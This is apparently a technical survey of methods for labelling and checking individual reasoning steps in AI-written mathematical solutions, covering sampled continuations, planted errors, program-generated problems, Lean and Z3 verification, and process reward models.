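In the June round, a referee could ask for minor revisions because of a mathematical slip or missing citations. For the October round, First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) had referees score correctness, exposition and attribution separately. In the results that First Proof (2026) announced, the best system solved nine of the ten problems, but only seven of its solutions had adequate citations. The organisers also introduced negative scores to encourage systems to submit nothing rather than a wrong proof that somebody has to read. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds into one success rate, because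 both the problems and the scoring changed.

Another way to handle disagreement is to report it. For problems from First Proof's first round, *RMA* (2026) counts a solution as correct only if every assigned expert accepts it and as incorrect only if every expert rejects it. Anything else is "inconclusive". Experts are also instructed to report uncertainty instead of guessing.

Referees' reports can be turned into labels for individual errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) does this for June proofs on which the referees agreed, leaving out one system whose proofs contained too many errors. It merges duplicate criticisms into a list whose entries quote the faulty passage, describe the fault and record which referees raised it. The list is useful for testing whether an automatic judge finds known errors, but it can't provide an error rate per step. A referee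 who has found a fatal gap has little reason to check the rest of the proof, so a passage without criticism may not have been checked.

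## Labels from sampled continuations, planted errors and generated problems

Training an automatic judge takes far more step labels than experts can supply. At the 16 minutes per step that Pandit and colleagues needed, labeling a set the size of PRM800K would take more than 200,000 hours. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to label steps without human readers. They can judge a step by how well a model does when it continues from there, insert an error at a known place in a correct solution, or have a program generate both the problem and its derivation.

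### Sampled continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, label a step by restarting a model just after it:

1. Keep the problem and the solution up to and including the step, and delete the rest.
2. Have a language model, the completer, finish the solution N times, with some randomness so that the continuations differ.
3. Compare each final answer with the reference answer.
4. Convert the count into a label. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the reference answer and 0 if none does. The soft label is the share that reach it.

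They used N = 8 to build their training data. If 3 of the 8 continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 3/8 = 0.375. The soft label is a rough estimate of this completer's chance of success from that point. Its standard error is √(0.375 × 0.625 / 8) ≈ 0.17, and an exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.76. Halving the standard error would take four times as many continuations per step.

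*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a binary search to reduce the number of continuations needed. The method, OmegaPRM, starts at the midpoint of a solution with a wrong answer. If any continuation from there reaches the correct answer, it looks for the first error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. In the paper's illustration, a quarter of the continuations succeed from step 4, half from step 6 and none from step 7, so step 7 is labelled the first error. With eight continuations per test, searching an eight-step solution takes 24 continuations, compared with 64 for testing every step. But if even one continuation reaches the correct answer by luck after a real error, the search moves to the wrong half.

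OmegaPRM also stores its continuations and searches them in turn for errors. It produced 15 million labels, while testing every step on the same computing budget produced 200,000. Its steps may not be complete thoughts, because the search stops at any piece of text shorter than about a sixteenth of an average solution.

### What a continuation label measures

Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". In the terms of Lee and Hockenmaier's survey, this is utility, and the cosine solution shows that a step can have high utility without being valid. In the version with 630°, step 2 states a false identity, but a completer that continues from it without correcting it will reach the correct answer, n = 90. If all eight continuations do so, the false step gets the highest possible score.

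With the original 568°, the same step leads to the wrong answer, 28, unless the completer corrects the mistake. Step 2 then correctly gets the label 0. But step 3, the true statement that cosine is an even function, also gets 0, because its continuations start from text that already contains the error. A continuation label covers all the steps up to a given point, so it can't distinguish an error in the last step from an error in an earlier one.

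A correct step can also score badly if the rest of the problem is too hard for the completer. Suppose the completer succeeds from a correct step one time in ten. With eight continuations, all of them will fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and the hard label will then call the step wrong. If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, the hard label will call that step correct 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% with eight. Sampling more continuations therefore mislabels fewer correct steps but more wrong ones.

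This may explain why hard labels became less accurate as N increased in a test by Wang and colleagues, who attributed the fall to wrong steps passing. They labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand and compared these labels with the automatic ones. With four continuations, the hard labels were 86% accurate, with a margin of error of about five points because the sample was small. The soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones as N grew.

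The labels also depend on the completer. In the same experiments, larger completers gave better labels, and completers did worse when their training data left out the questions under test. These were 2023 models, which mostly continued from whatever they were given. A newer model that rereads its work may repair a bad step and reach the right answer, so a better completer could well make wrong steps look right more often. If the reference answer itself is wrong, a sound derivation gets zeros at the steps that determine the answer.

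### The Qwen team's comparison

Alibaba's Qwen team tried to build a judge from continuation labels, with disappointing results. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the team then compared three sources of labels by training a judge on each and testing it on *PROCESSBENCH*. The *PROCESSBENCH* scores below are the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one. The last column gives the share of correct answers on a separate collection of problems, where the judge picks one of eight solutions to each.

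| Source of the training labels | Training samples | Grade-school problems | Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | *PROCESSBENCH* average | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model reading each step | The same 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 others | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Only the first two rows use the same solutions, so some of the advantage of the human labels may come from the solutions that people labelled. Continuation labels did best on the easy problems and worst on the hard ones. On another Olympiad-level set, the judge trained on continuation labels accepted only 41% of the error-free solutions, while the judge trained on the model's verdicts accepted 97%. This would be expected if the completer often failed to finish hard problems from correct steps, but that can't be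 the whole explanation, because a judge trained on the original *Math-Shepherd* data accepted 94% of the error-free solutions and located hardly any errors.

The order reverses in the last column, though the differences are small. Taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than any of the three judges. The reversal makes sense, since choosing a solution with the right answer is close to what continuation labels measure. A judge gets no credit in this test for rejecting a solution that has a right answer but a bad step.

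Zhang and colleagues also kept only the solutions for which continuations and the language model put the error in the same place, about 40% of the 860,000. Either method could be wrong about the rest. Training on the kept solutions gave about the same *PROCESSBENCH* score as training on all of the language model's labels, so the discarded solutions had added little.

They advise anyone who has to use continuation labels to call a step wrong only when all the continuations fail, since every stricter cut-off they tried made the judge worse. The choice between hard and soft labels is less settled. Hard labels were clearly better after the filtering by agreement, whereas Luo and colleagues had found soft labels better, at 70.1% accuracy against 63.3%. *SCAN* (2025), which tries to clean up such labels, names noise and the amount of computing required as the method's two main problems. For measuring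 how often models reason badly, a bigger problem than noise is that even with unlimited continuations, the share of steps labelled 0 would show how often a particular completer gets stuck, and some of those steps would be valid.

### Planting errors in correct solutions

If researchers introduce an error into one step of a correct solution, they know where the error is. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain errors, using a different prompt for each kind of error. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and found that more than 92% of the changes were correct and reasonable. If that sample is representative, up to about 500 problems have a faulty change.

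*PRMBench* has nine categories, and some aren't errors of validity. Redundant steps and circular reasoning make up 1,516 of the problems, or 24%. Song and colleagues say that redundant steps don't affect correctness, so a judge asked only about validity would be right to pass them. Another 165 problems contain no error and test whether a judge rejects an unfamiliar but correct solution. The other six categories cover false statements, contradictions between steps, rules borrowed from a field where they don't apply, false claims made very confidently, missing conditions, and statements altered so slightly that they still look right.

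Anyone who plants an error must also decide what to do with the text after it. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) replaces one number in the middle of a solution and leaves the final answer correct. A judge that relies only on the final answer will accept the altered solution, so a rejection shows that the judge used the reasoning. But the rest of the solution still uses the original number, so a judge can find the error by comparing the numbers, without following the mathematics.

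*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) avoids this by recalculating every later step from the wrong value, as a person who had made the mistake would. A program generated all 1,400 of its traces, which makes the recalculation easy. For ordinary solutions, researchers usually ask a language model to make these changes. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tells the model to insert exactly one subtle error, make it look natural, change the final answer and keep all the other steps identical. The last two instructions can conflict. In the prompt's own example, Sara buys four apples at $2 and two oranges at $3. The planted error is 2 × 3 = 5, so the next line also has to change, from 8 + 6 = 14 to 8 + 5 = 13. That second line is wrong under strict marking but right under carried-forward marking, so a set built this way still needs a marking rule.

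The mix of planted errors reflects which kinds are convenient to plant. Logical gaps are the most common kind in *Trojan-Bench(H)*, a set of 77 Olympiad proofs in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026). They are used in 35% of the proofs, partly because they are easier to control. The mix matters because some kinds of error are much easier to find than others. In *MAMath-Bench* (2026), several systems detected nearly all the repeated or plainly wrong steps, but most detected almost none of the steps in the wrong order.

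Researchers can also set the difficulty afterwards by removing easy cases. *FLAWS* (2025), which plants errors in scientific papers, filtered out errors that were too easy to find, leaving 39% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% of those written by GPT-5. A judge's score on the remaining errors depends heavily on how strict the filter is.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Pandit and colleagues object that planted errors may differ from those models make on their own. They also point out that *PRMBench* starts partly from text written by people, which can differ from a model's in style and substance. They collected natural errors instead, as did Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues. Planting errors gives researchers more control. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) had to show people the same problem in several formats with one error in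 each, which would be hard to arrange with natural errors.

The best evidence on this comes from *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025), which tried to train three small models to correct their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. A fifth of the training traces contained planted errors, each followed by an acknowledgement of the mistake and the correct step. The team then cut off new traces just after their first error and checked whether the model acknowledged the mistake in its next step. Some of these errors were planted, and others came from a copy of the same model trained only on correct traces.

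On Sudoku, one model recognised 94% of the planted errors and 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, another model recognised 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones. The smallest drop in recognition that Wu and colleagues report was from 100% of planted errors to 78% of natural ones.

The planted errors were not obviously unrealistic. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues took 100 traces in which a model had made an error and generated 10,000 planted errors at the same point in each. At least one planted error matched the natural one exactly in 95% to 99% of the traces, depending on the model. They conclude that the difference lies in the context, because they planted errors at random places, while a model errs where something in the problem misleads it.

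The experiment doesn't show how much *PRMBench* overstates a judge's ability. The models were tiny, and the natural errors they judged came from near-copies of themselves, which presumably have the same blind spots. An unrelated judge might catch more of these errors. A direct test would give one judge planted and natural errors in solutions of similar difficulty and score both in the same way. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran the same judges on *PRMBench* and *PROCESSBENCH* but used different measures, so the scores can't be compared directly. Until then, it seems safest to treat a high score on planted errors as an upper estimate of the judge's ability.

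### Problems written by a program

A program that generates a problem can also store every fact in it and how each one follows from the others. The program can then check each step of a model's solution, and any errors it finds are ones the model made itself, although the problem is artificial.

PrOntoQA, which Saparov and He introduced in the early 2020s, tests logical reasoning. It builds each question from a small invented world written in formal logic, and a program translates each sentence of the model's answer back into logic to check whether it follows.

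iGSM does the same for school-style word problems. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, describe how it works. The program draws a graph in which every quantity points to the quantities needed to compute it, then turns the graph into sentences. In one problem, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks, each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios at Central High is the sum of the two. All arithmetic in iGSM starts again from 0 at 23, so the sum is 30 − 23 = 7. A solution may compute the 17 and the 13 in either order, but the film studios must come after both. If a trace starts with the film studios, the program knows that the step is premature, whatever number the model writes.

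The graph also gives the correct label in cases that a cruder method gets wrong. Ye and colleagues tried planting errors by copying a later step to an earlier place, but they acknowledge that some of the copied steps may not be errors, because the order of some steps doesn't matter. They preferred to plant errors with programs rather than language models because they saw no evidence that GPT-4 could produce errors reliably.

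iGSM's designers achieved this precision by excluding difficult arithmetic and everyday knowledge. The numbers never exceed 22, and no problem depends on knowing, for example, that a burning candle gets shorter. An error rate on iGSM is therefore weak evidence of how often a model miscalculates or relies on false beliefs, two common reasons for a wrong step in ordinary work. Solutions also follow a fixed sentence pattern. A model that writes freely has to be taught the pattern or have its prose translated into it, in which case the check is only as exact as the translation. Lee and Hockenmaier doubt that checking against a graph will extend to common-sense questions or to mathematics much beyond arithmetic word problems, where a solution has no simple graph.

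More recent work has extended the range of problems. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* returns to ordinary arithmetic, with templates for percentages, geometry and compound interest, though its problems take only two to four steps. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, use planning puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which each step is a move. At each position, their program tries random moves, grades each one using planning software and writes it as a sentence. It then makes the best move and repeats. This produced 984,974 graded steps from 14,714 puzzles of 11 kinds.

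The grades separate moves that break the rules from moves that merely don't help:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The rules do not allow the move |
| 0.25 | The move is legal, but the goal can no longer be reached |
| 0.5 | The move is legal, but the best plan now goes back through an earlier position |
| 0.75 | The move is legal but is not part of any shortest solution |
| 1 | The move is part of a shortest solution |

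In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, pushing a box into the wrong corner is legal but makes the puzzle impossible to solve, while walking through a wall is illegal. Sampled continuations could give both moves a score of 0, but the planner grades them differently. Someone who cares only about validity can treat the planner's grade 0 as wrong and every other grade as right.

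These steps are further from natural reasoning than iGSM's, because no language model wrote them. The wrong moves are random, so the objection to planted errors applies to them too. The program always continues from the best move, so it never grades a move made after an earlier mistake. The puzzles are also short, with best solutions averaging about eight moves, because Pisano and Navigli left out those with very long solutions. Even so, adding these labels to PRM800K and the *Math-Shepherd* data produced better judges for mathematics and other subjects, so at least some of what a judge learns from random moves in puzzles carries over to text that models write.

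## Checking steps with formal proof tools

Planning software can check every move in a puzzle because the puzzle's rules are part of the program. An ordinary mathematical argument has no such program, but general tools for logic and proofs can check each step once the argument is translated into their language. The tools apply their rules exactly, so most mistakes come from the translation, which a language model now usually does.

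### What Lean and Z3 check

Lean is a proof assistant. The user states a theorem in Lean's formal language and writes a proof, usually as a list of commands called tactics. At each point, Lean records the available facts and the remaining goal. A tactic changes this record, for example by adding a fact or splitting the goal into cases, and the proof is complete when no goal is left. Many definitions and known theorems come from Mathlib, a library that Lean's users maintain.

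A short proof that 2t ≤ 1 + t² for every real number t shows how sentences become statements that Lean can check:

| Sentence in the proof | What Lean has to confirm |
|---|---|
| A square is never negative, so (t − 1)² ≥ 0. | This is an instance of a theorem in Mathlib. |
| Multiplied out, (t − 1)² is t² − 2t + 1. | The two sides are equal by the rules of algebra. |
| So t² − 2t + 1 ≥ 0. | Putting the second line into the first gives this. |
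| So 2t ≤ 1 + t². | This follows by rearranging the inequality. |

If the second sentence had said t² − t + 1, Lean would have reported an error at that line.

Z3 is a constraint solver that takes a set of formulas and looks for values that make them all true. To check a reasoning step, a researcher gives it the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If no values fit, the conclusion follows from the premises. Any values that do fit are a counterexample.

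*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The known facts are A, "if A then B" and "if B then C", and the question is whether C follows. The first step derives B from A and "if A then B", and Z3 confirms it. The second step derives C from B and "if A then B". Z3 finds that both premises can be true while C is false, so this step is invalid. A test of the final answer would have missed the error, because C does follow from the known facts, but only through "if B then C", which the step didn't use.

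Kamoi and colleagues labelled 40,000 steps with formal tools. Half came from logic problems, which they checked with Z3, and half from proofs about school-level word problems, which they checked with Isabelle, another proof assistant. In the logic problems they tested each step by itself, which amounts to carried-forward marking. Exactly half of the steps are wrong, so the collection can't show how often the models err. The models wrote their solutions in formal syntax from the start, and the team sampled again until the format was valid. This avoids translation but restricts the method to problems that already have a formal version. Judges trained on the labels still got better at finding errors in ordinary written solutions.

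### How LeanPRM turns Lean's verdicts into labels

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues wanted labels for proofs written in prose. They started with about 17,800 theorems that other people had stated in Lean. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, wrote a proof of each theorem in a single pass, as numbered sentences, each paired with the Lean line that carried it out. The team wanted to keep the model's mistakes, so they didn't show it Lean's response, which would have led it to repair them or give up.

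Lean then checked the lines in order. Since each sentence has its own line, a failure can be traced to one sentence, but the cause may not be a mathematical error. One proof relied on the true fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, and Lean rejected the line only because it referred to the theorem in a form that the installed version of Mathlib did not accept. Another proof had to find a suitable number n larger than an arbitrary bound N but proposed n = 1, and Lean rejected that line because the mathematics was wrong.

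A second model call sorted these cases. If the whole proof passed, the model checked that the prose matched the Lean lines. If the proof failed because of a coding error, the model could patch the code once without changing the mathematics. It assigned each remaining failure to one of ten classes, six for faults in the mathematics and four for faults in the formal version. It could also discard a proof, for example when the prose and the Lean lines did not match.

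Every step from the first failure onwards counts as wrong. If a proof stops before it reaches its conclusion, the last step counts as wrong. In one such proof, that step only introduces the letter S for a sum.

After removing duplicates and unsuitable texts, the team had 13,007 labelled proofs. They then dropped every proof whose first failure was in one of the four formal classes. This left 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps. Of these proofs, 6,370 are correct throughout and 4,264 contain an error.

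The proportion of faulty proofs, 40%, mostly reflects where the theorems came from. In the final collection, 75% of the proofs for theorems from one large source are faulty, compared with 6% for the other large source. The team had picked problems marked as hard from the first source.

### What the audit found

No person labelled any of these steps, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues audited the labels with another model, Claude Opus 5, without showing it the labels. It first read 100 proofs from the collection before the formal failures were dropped, and gave a usable answer for 99. It disputed the label on 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct. It found an error in 27 of the 47 proofs labelled incorrect and no error in the other 20.

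In a second audit, the model checked whether 30 flagged steps from each of six classes were true and adequately justified.

| Class of the first failure | Share of faulty proofs before the formal failures were dropped | Flagged steps judged sound |
|---|---|---|
| *Faults in the formal version* | | |
| Automatic tactic could not do what was asked | 13.4% | 23 of 30 |
| Other | 9.5% | 26 of 30 |
| Theorem applied where its formal conditions fail | 9.2% | 26 of 30 |
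| Rewriting in the wrong direction | 2.7% | 28 of 30 |
| *Faults in the mathematics* | | |
| Unjustified assumption | 21.3% | 13 of 30 |
| Invalid bound in an inequality | 11.3% | 13 of 30 |

The first four rows are the reason for dropping the formal failures. The last two rows describe proofs that are still in the collection. In each of these two classes, the auditor found nothing wrong with 13 of the 30 steps labeled wrong, for a total of 26 of 60 (43%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 32% to 56%).

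These two classes account for about half of the remaining faulty proofs, and the second audit did not cover the other four mathematical classes. If the same share held for all of them, about 1,850 of the 4,264 faulty proofs would have their first error marked at a sound step.

The team thinks most of the 26 steps are correct mathematics, but their Lean lines failed for formal reasons and the second model then misclassified them. The auditor may also have been too lenient. In the proof about 1,985 numbers described earlier, Claude Opus 5 accepted the step labeled as the first error and first objected to the one after it. Human experts would have to read the disputed steps to settle which explanation is right.

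The "correct" labels therefore look dependable, but the "incorrect" ones much less so. Labels like these can still be used to train a useful judge, but a count of the "incorrect" ones could greatly overstate how often Claude's proofs go wrong.

### When Lean accepts a proof but the prose is wrong

LeanPRM's audit is mainly about false alarms, but a formal check can also miss an error in the written proof. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. First, the check may cover more than one step at once. If a proof argues from a to b and then from b to c, a system that uses Lean to derive c from a may succeed by another route, even if the step from a to b is invalid. Second, the translation into Lean may leave out a condition, reverse an implication or weaken the conclusion, so Lean proves a different claim from the one in the written proof.

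*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), the paper behind the October 2026 reports on this problem, includes an example that is easy to check by hand. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof uses the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are nonnegative. This factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the original expression is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write this argument in Lean. It found the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof, so Lean confirmed the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

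Their main case is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. OpenAI published the proof both as a paper and in Lean. In one lemma, the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order m using derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it proves a weaker bound. The paper and the Lean code also give different bounds for a term involving the fluid's pressure, reached by different arguments.

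A proof that Lean has checked establishes the formal theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the Navier–Stokes theorem to be correct. They argue that the code can't confirm that the written steps are valid, because it proves some of them differently or not at all. They don't claim that the written proof contains an error, but finding out how many of its steps are valid still requires checking them directly.

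The mismatch follows from how people usually produce such code. A model writes a Lean proof, reads the error messages and revises until Lean accepts it. This process doesn't reward the model for keeping to the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the model can only succeed by departing from it. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in students' proofs, where silently repairing a flawed argument would hide the flaw from the student. The system shows each step next to a plain-language version of its formal translation, so that the student can check whether the step was interpreted correctly. This helps, although the translation back into plain language can also be wrong.

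Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, a task that no program can solve in general. This claim is about the worst case, so it can't be used to estimate how often a model mistranslates an ordinary step.

The formal theorem may also differ from the one people have in mind. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) points out that a checked proof establishes the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions it uses. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the intended one. It writes Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. Lean accepts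 it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof of it.

A correct Lean theorem may also cover less than the paper's main theorem. By Xena's count, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results that came with such code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of those papers proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

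### FaithSieve's narrower checks

FaithSieve tries to prevent both kinds of mismatch by giving Lean one small inference at a time and testing the translation before using the result. Given a numbered proof, it works as follows:

1. A language model splits each step into smaller inferences, with instructions not to correct anything.
2. For each inference, it records the facts available beforehand, what the inference adds and what remains to prove.
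3. It rates how suspicious each inference looks, then selects the earliest suspicious one and up to six inferences before it.
4. It turns each selected inference into an explicit claim, called an obligation. If the proof splits into cases, for example, one obligation is that the cases cover every possibility.
5. It writes the obligation in Lean and scores how faithful the translation is. If the score is too low, it tries again.
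6. It tries to prove the Lean statement or, if the inference looks wrong, to prove the opposite. If neither works within ten minutes, the result is inconclusive.
7. It combines the evidence and names the first wrong step in the original numbering, or accepts the proof.

Purely numerical claims skip Lean and go to a simple calculator. The faithfulness score for the other obligations is

S_faith = √(S_prem × S_conc) × S_hol

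S_prem measures how well the Lean statement preserves the premises of the obligation. A language model scores each premise from 0 (missing or contradicted) to 1 (exactly preserved), and S_prem is the average. S_conc is the corresponding score for the conclusion. S_hol is the average of five overall ratings, including ones for whether the implication runs in the right direction and whether the statement is trivial.

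Suppose an obligation has four premises and the translation drops one of them, so that S_prem is 0.75. If the conclusion is exact and S_hol is 0.9, the score is √(0.75 × 1) × 0.9 ≈ 0.78. Because the formula multiplies its parts, a translation with the wrong conclusion scores 0 however well it preserves the premises. The translation must also pass separate checks on direction, logical roles and the conclusion, so a statement that proves the converse fails even if its average is high.

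In one proof, a step derived a = 4/3 from the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14. FaithSieve found the error by using Lean to prove that a is not 4/3. The explanation printed beside this example adds twice the second equation to the first and wrongly gets 30a = 24, or a = 4/5. The correct sum is 30a = 48, which gives a = 8/5, so Lean's theorem still holds.

Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on 350 proofs of Olympiad-style problems in algebra and number theory. GPT-4o had written the proofs, and doctoral students in mathematics had marked the first error, if any, in each. The system had to identify the first wrong step or accept the proof as correct. Running on GPT-5.4, it did this correctly for 81.43% of the proofs, compared with 72.29% when GPT-5.4 judged them directly. On 200 university-level proofs, the scores were 84.5% and 75.0%.

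On the Olympiad set, FaithSieve's gain is 32 proofs. Nineteen of these are correct proofs that GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected when judging directly, and the other 13 are faulty proofs in which FaithSieve located the error better. Both methods accepted 8 of the 197 faulty proofs. Exact localisation, measured only on the faulty proofs, rose from 67.5% to 74.1%, a smaller gain than the headline one.

Lean helped only when a faithfulness test filtered its evidence. Loosening or switching off the test lowered accuracy to 70.86%, slightly below direct judging. Accuracy fell to 60.86% when the system worked on whole steps instead of small inferences, and was 73.43% when it used small inferences without formal checks.

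The faithfulness test is unreliable. Two experts compared 135 Lean statements with the obligations they were meant to express and found 20 unfaithful. The test had accepted 13 of those 20. Some were trivially true, and others had extra assumptions or a weaker conclusion. Of the statements that passed, 89% were faithful, but this was because most translations in the sample were good, so a pass is weak evidence that a doubtful translation is faithful.

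FaithSieve also used about 137 times as many tokens per problem as direct judging, but the extra computing alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. On 200 simpler reasoning problems, a smaller model scored 51% by voting 241 times on each, which took about as much computing as FaithSieve. FaithSieve scored 61% with the same model.

### Z3 outside mathematics

Reasoning about everyday facts is harder to formalise because much of it relies on unstated assumptions. *When the Chain Breaks* describes a system that checks facts and logic separately. A language model picks out the sentences that make checkable claims and finds the earlier sentences each one relies on. The system checks the facts with a web search. To check the logic, the model translates each sentence and its premises into formulas, then into a program that runs the Z3 solver.

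In the paper's example, the task is to calculate how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble telescope and 2025. The trace gives the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990, then computes 2025 − 1992. The subtraction follows correctly from the stated year, so a logic check should pass it, and only the search can find the mistake.

To test the system, annotators labelled 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. The system found about 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of its flags were right. GPT-5, given a simple prompt to judge whether each sentence was wrong, found about 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were right. These figures cover the system as a whole, so they don't show how many of the false alarms came from Z3. The fact-checker could also have raised some of them, since it flags any claim for which the search finds conflicting evidence or none.

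Z3 will also cause some false alarms, because a step fails if it relies on even a small unstated premise, as the earlier inference about Juan the bachelor does. A model can supply such premises, but if it adds too much, a bad inference will pass. The designers chose to accept more false alarms to miss fewer errors, and they let the user make the final decision on each flag. That suits a tool for finding suspicious sentences, but an error rate computed from its raw flags would be much too high.

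The check also does not cover sentences that make no checkable claim, such as those that only state what the model will try next. These made up 42% of the 2,030 sentences in the 13 traces.

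## How automatic judges score a step

Proof tools need a formal version of each step, but most automatic judges score the prose directly. These judges differ mainly in how much of the trace they take as input and how much computation they do before giving a score.

### Early text metrics

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) built the 18 scores in *ROSCOE* from existing tools for comparing texts. Some use embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A step's alignment with the problem is (1 + c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity between the step and the closest sentence in the problem. Others use a language-inference model, which estimates whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. If the most contradictory pair of steps in a trace has a contradiction probability of 0.9, the trace scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

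Such scores can catch a step that repeats another, goes off topic or contradicts the problem, but they are poorly suited to checking arithmetic. "Four pens cost 14 euros" aligns well with the problem about Maya because both are about pens and euros, and the inference model would have to multiply 4 by 3 to detect the contradiction. In tests with planted errors, the contradiction scores' correlation with the presence of an error reached 0.92 in deductive arguments but only 0.33 in competition mathematics. Cut-offs also did not carry over between datasets. A cut-off of about 0.95 identified repeated steps in one dataset but would have flagged nearly every sound trace in another.

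*ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) splits each step into premises and a conclusion, then uses an inference model to estimate whether the premises entail the conclusion. In one of its examples, the premises are that the moon is a kind of moon and the earth is a kind of planet, and the conclusion is that the moon and the earth are planets. The conclusion doesn't follow, so the step should get a low score. A separate check looks for contradictions between the conclusion and each earlier statement individually, so it can miss a conclusion that conflicts only with two earlier statements combined.

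ReCEval also measures information gain, which is how much a step helps a model predict the answer. In Lee and Hockenmaier's notation, the gain from a step t is

log g(a | q, t) − log g′(a | q)

Here a is the answer and q is the question, to which ReCEval adds the earlier steps. The model g predicts the answer from input that includes the step, and g′ predicts it without the step. Suppose Maya's correct change is 8 euros, and g′ assigns that answer a probability of 0.2. Given the step "four pens cost 12 euros", g assigns it 0.8. With base-2 logarithms, the gain is log₂ 0.8 − log₂ 0.2 = 2 bits. A step stating that 20 euros is 2,000 cents would leave the probability at 0.2, so its gain would be 0.

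This measures utility, and the result depends on which answer a stands for. If the false step "four pens cost 14 euros" lowers the probability of the correct answer, 8 euros, from 0.2 to 0.05, its gain towards that answer is −2 bits. But Prasad and colleagues measure the gain towards the trace's own answer, which here is 6 euros. If the false step raises the probability of 6 euros from 0.05 to 0.8, its gain is 4 bits, more than the true step's.

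Even good steps don't always bring a gain. In 27% of the human-written solutions that Prasad and colleagues examined, at least one step had no positive gain. Their scores matched human ratings of overall quality on grade-school problems better than ROSCOE's did (0.36 against 0.28) but did worse on arithmetic errors (0.32 against 0.44). *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) later used a related measure to make training labels, and the resulting judges found errors better than judges trained on sampled continuations.

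In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a judge instead of comparing texts. The judge, ReasonEval, is a language model trained on PRM800K. Its output layer gives each step a probability for each of the dataset's three labels: positive, neutral (correct but no progress) and negative. A step's validity score is the sum of the positive and neutral probabilities, and its redundancy score is the neutral probability. If the remark about cents gets probabilities of 0.15, 0.75 and 0.10, its validity is 0.90 and its redundancy is 0.75. The whole solution gets the lowest validity score and the highest redundancy score of any of its steps.

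Xia and colleagues tested ReasonEval on 159 solutions that all had correct final answers, 83 of which contained a wrong step. They report the AUC, the probability that a judge ranks a random faulty solution as more suspicious than a random sound one, so guessing gives 50%. The best version of ReasonEval reached 91% and a judge trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels reached 77%, while two groups of ROSCOE text metrics reached 50% and 58%. The trained judges were worse at detecting redundant steps than invalid ones, and no version of ReasonEval exceeded 66% on redundancy.

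### Process reward models

ReasonEval works much like a process reward model. In the process reward model that *Let's Verify Step by Step* describes, a language model reads the problem and the solution in one pass and predicts, after the last token of each step, whether the step is correct. Because the model reads from left to right, a step's score depends only on the problem and the solution up to the end of that step.

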